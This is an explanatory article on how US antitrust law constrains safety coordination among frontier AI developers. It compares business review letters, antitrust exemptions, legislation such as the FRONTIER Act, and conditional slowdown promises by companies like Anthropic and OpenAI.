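Senate supporters of an antitrust exemption tried to attach one to the annual defense bill. They had secured a narrow version earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill by late November.

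### The missing guidelines

Companies could judge the risk of an agreement more easily if the Justice Department and the FTC had not withdrawn their general guidelines in December 2024. The guidelines, issued in 2000, described "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to harm competition. The agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Ferguson, who was a commissioner but not yet the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal.

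Several respondents to the agencies' 2026 inquiry sought protection for safety cooperation among AI developers, according to Felstead. New guidelines were still unfinished in July. Woodward said in September that the government was also considering whether to update its 2014 statement on cybersecurity to cover AI. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts were still asking for guidance on AI.

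New guidelines would help most with agreements that are probably lawful already. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The agencies could also explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, as Felstead recommends, but they can't change the statute.

### Four routes to a costly promise

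A costly agreement needs to be lawful, and each developer needs a reason to keep it. The available ways of reaching an agreement differ in how well they meet these two requirements.

| Route | Does it remove the legal obstacle? | Does it remove the incentive to defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Partly; states and private plaintiffs can still sue | No |
| Antitrust exemption | Yes, for the conduct it covers | No, but it could let companies enforce a contract |
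| Legislation that sets the limits | Yes | Yes, if officials detect and punish violations |
| Unilateral promises that depend on rivals' conduct | Mostly, if each company really decides alone | Partly, if rivals can see violations and respond quickly |

The most modest route is a business review letter. Developers could describe a shared test to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favorable answer would reassure cautious lawyers, but it could not have stopped the four consumers in California from suing. It also would not make a developer keep a promise that had become expensive.

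An exemption would offer more protection, though only from American law. The European Union could still object to a joint limit on technical progress. An exemption would also not give anyone a reason to comply, as the Depression-era codes showed.

It could, however, allow developers to write penalties into an enforceable contract. Suppose a company would gain $500 million by ignoring a waiting period, and evaluators have an 80% chance of catching it (invented figures). The penalty would have to be more than $625 million to make cheating unprofitable. Developers could pay deposits so that nobody would have to collect the penalty from an unwilling company.

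Legislation can solve both problems, because companies may lawfully obey a statute and a regulator can punish those that don't. It also covers companies that would never volunteer. Amodei made this point even in his September essay, and in November he argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

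The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would not go nearly that far. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most of these are audit and disclosure terms that developers already accept voluntarily. A version published on November 19 would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

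A law limiting pace would need an agency that could enforce it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that in July the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet models, similar to the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a body might combine the developers' technical knowledge with legal authority, but it could also be lenient if the developers had too much influence over it.

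### Promises that depend on rivals

The remaining route, which needs no new law, is for a company to announce that it will slow down if its rivals do. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and it could verify that they had.

Such a promise can change the incentives. In the earlier safety example, a firm gained by cheating only until its rivals responded, so it would do better to keep spending if they had credibly promised to stop as soon as it did. But if all three firms wait for the others, none may ever start. Either one firm has to move first or all three have to settle on a start date, which looks more like an agreement.

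A condition can also loosen safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its own in response to a less careful rival. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment. Even so, one careless company could give the others a reason to lower their standards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise about training, so its decision later that year to delay its next model was voluntary, and the company can reverse it.

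In an older promise, OpenAI's charter says that if a responsible rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most valuable work) first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter suggests this would apply once the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but nobody has the authority to decide when a rival has reached that point. Felstead notes that merely stopping would be a unilateral act, while helping the rival would require its consent and could become an illegal agreement.

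The same difficulty affects any conditional promise precise enough to work. Rivals can respond to one another only if they know what triggers a slowdown, what ends it and whether everyone has complied. As Felstead points out, commitments to notify rivals, verify compliance and penalize defectors are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that the companies had an agreement.
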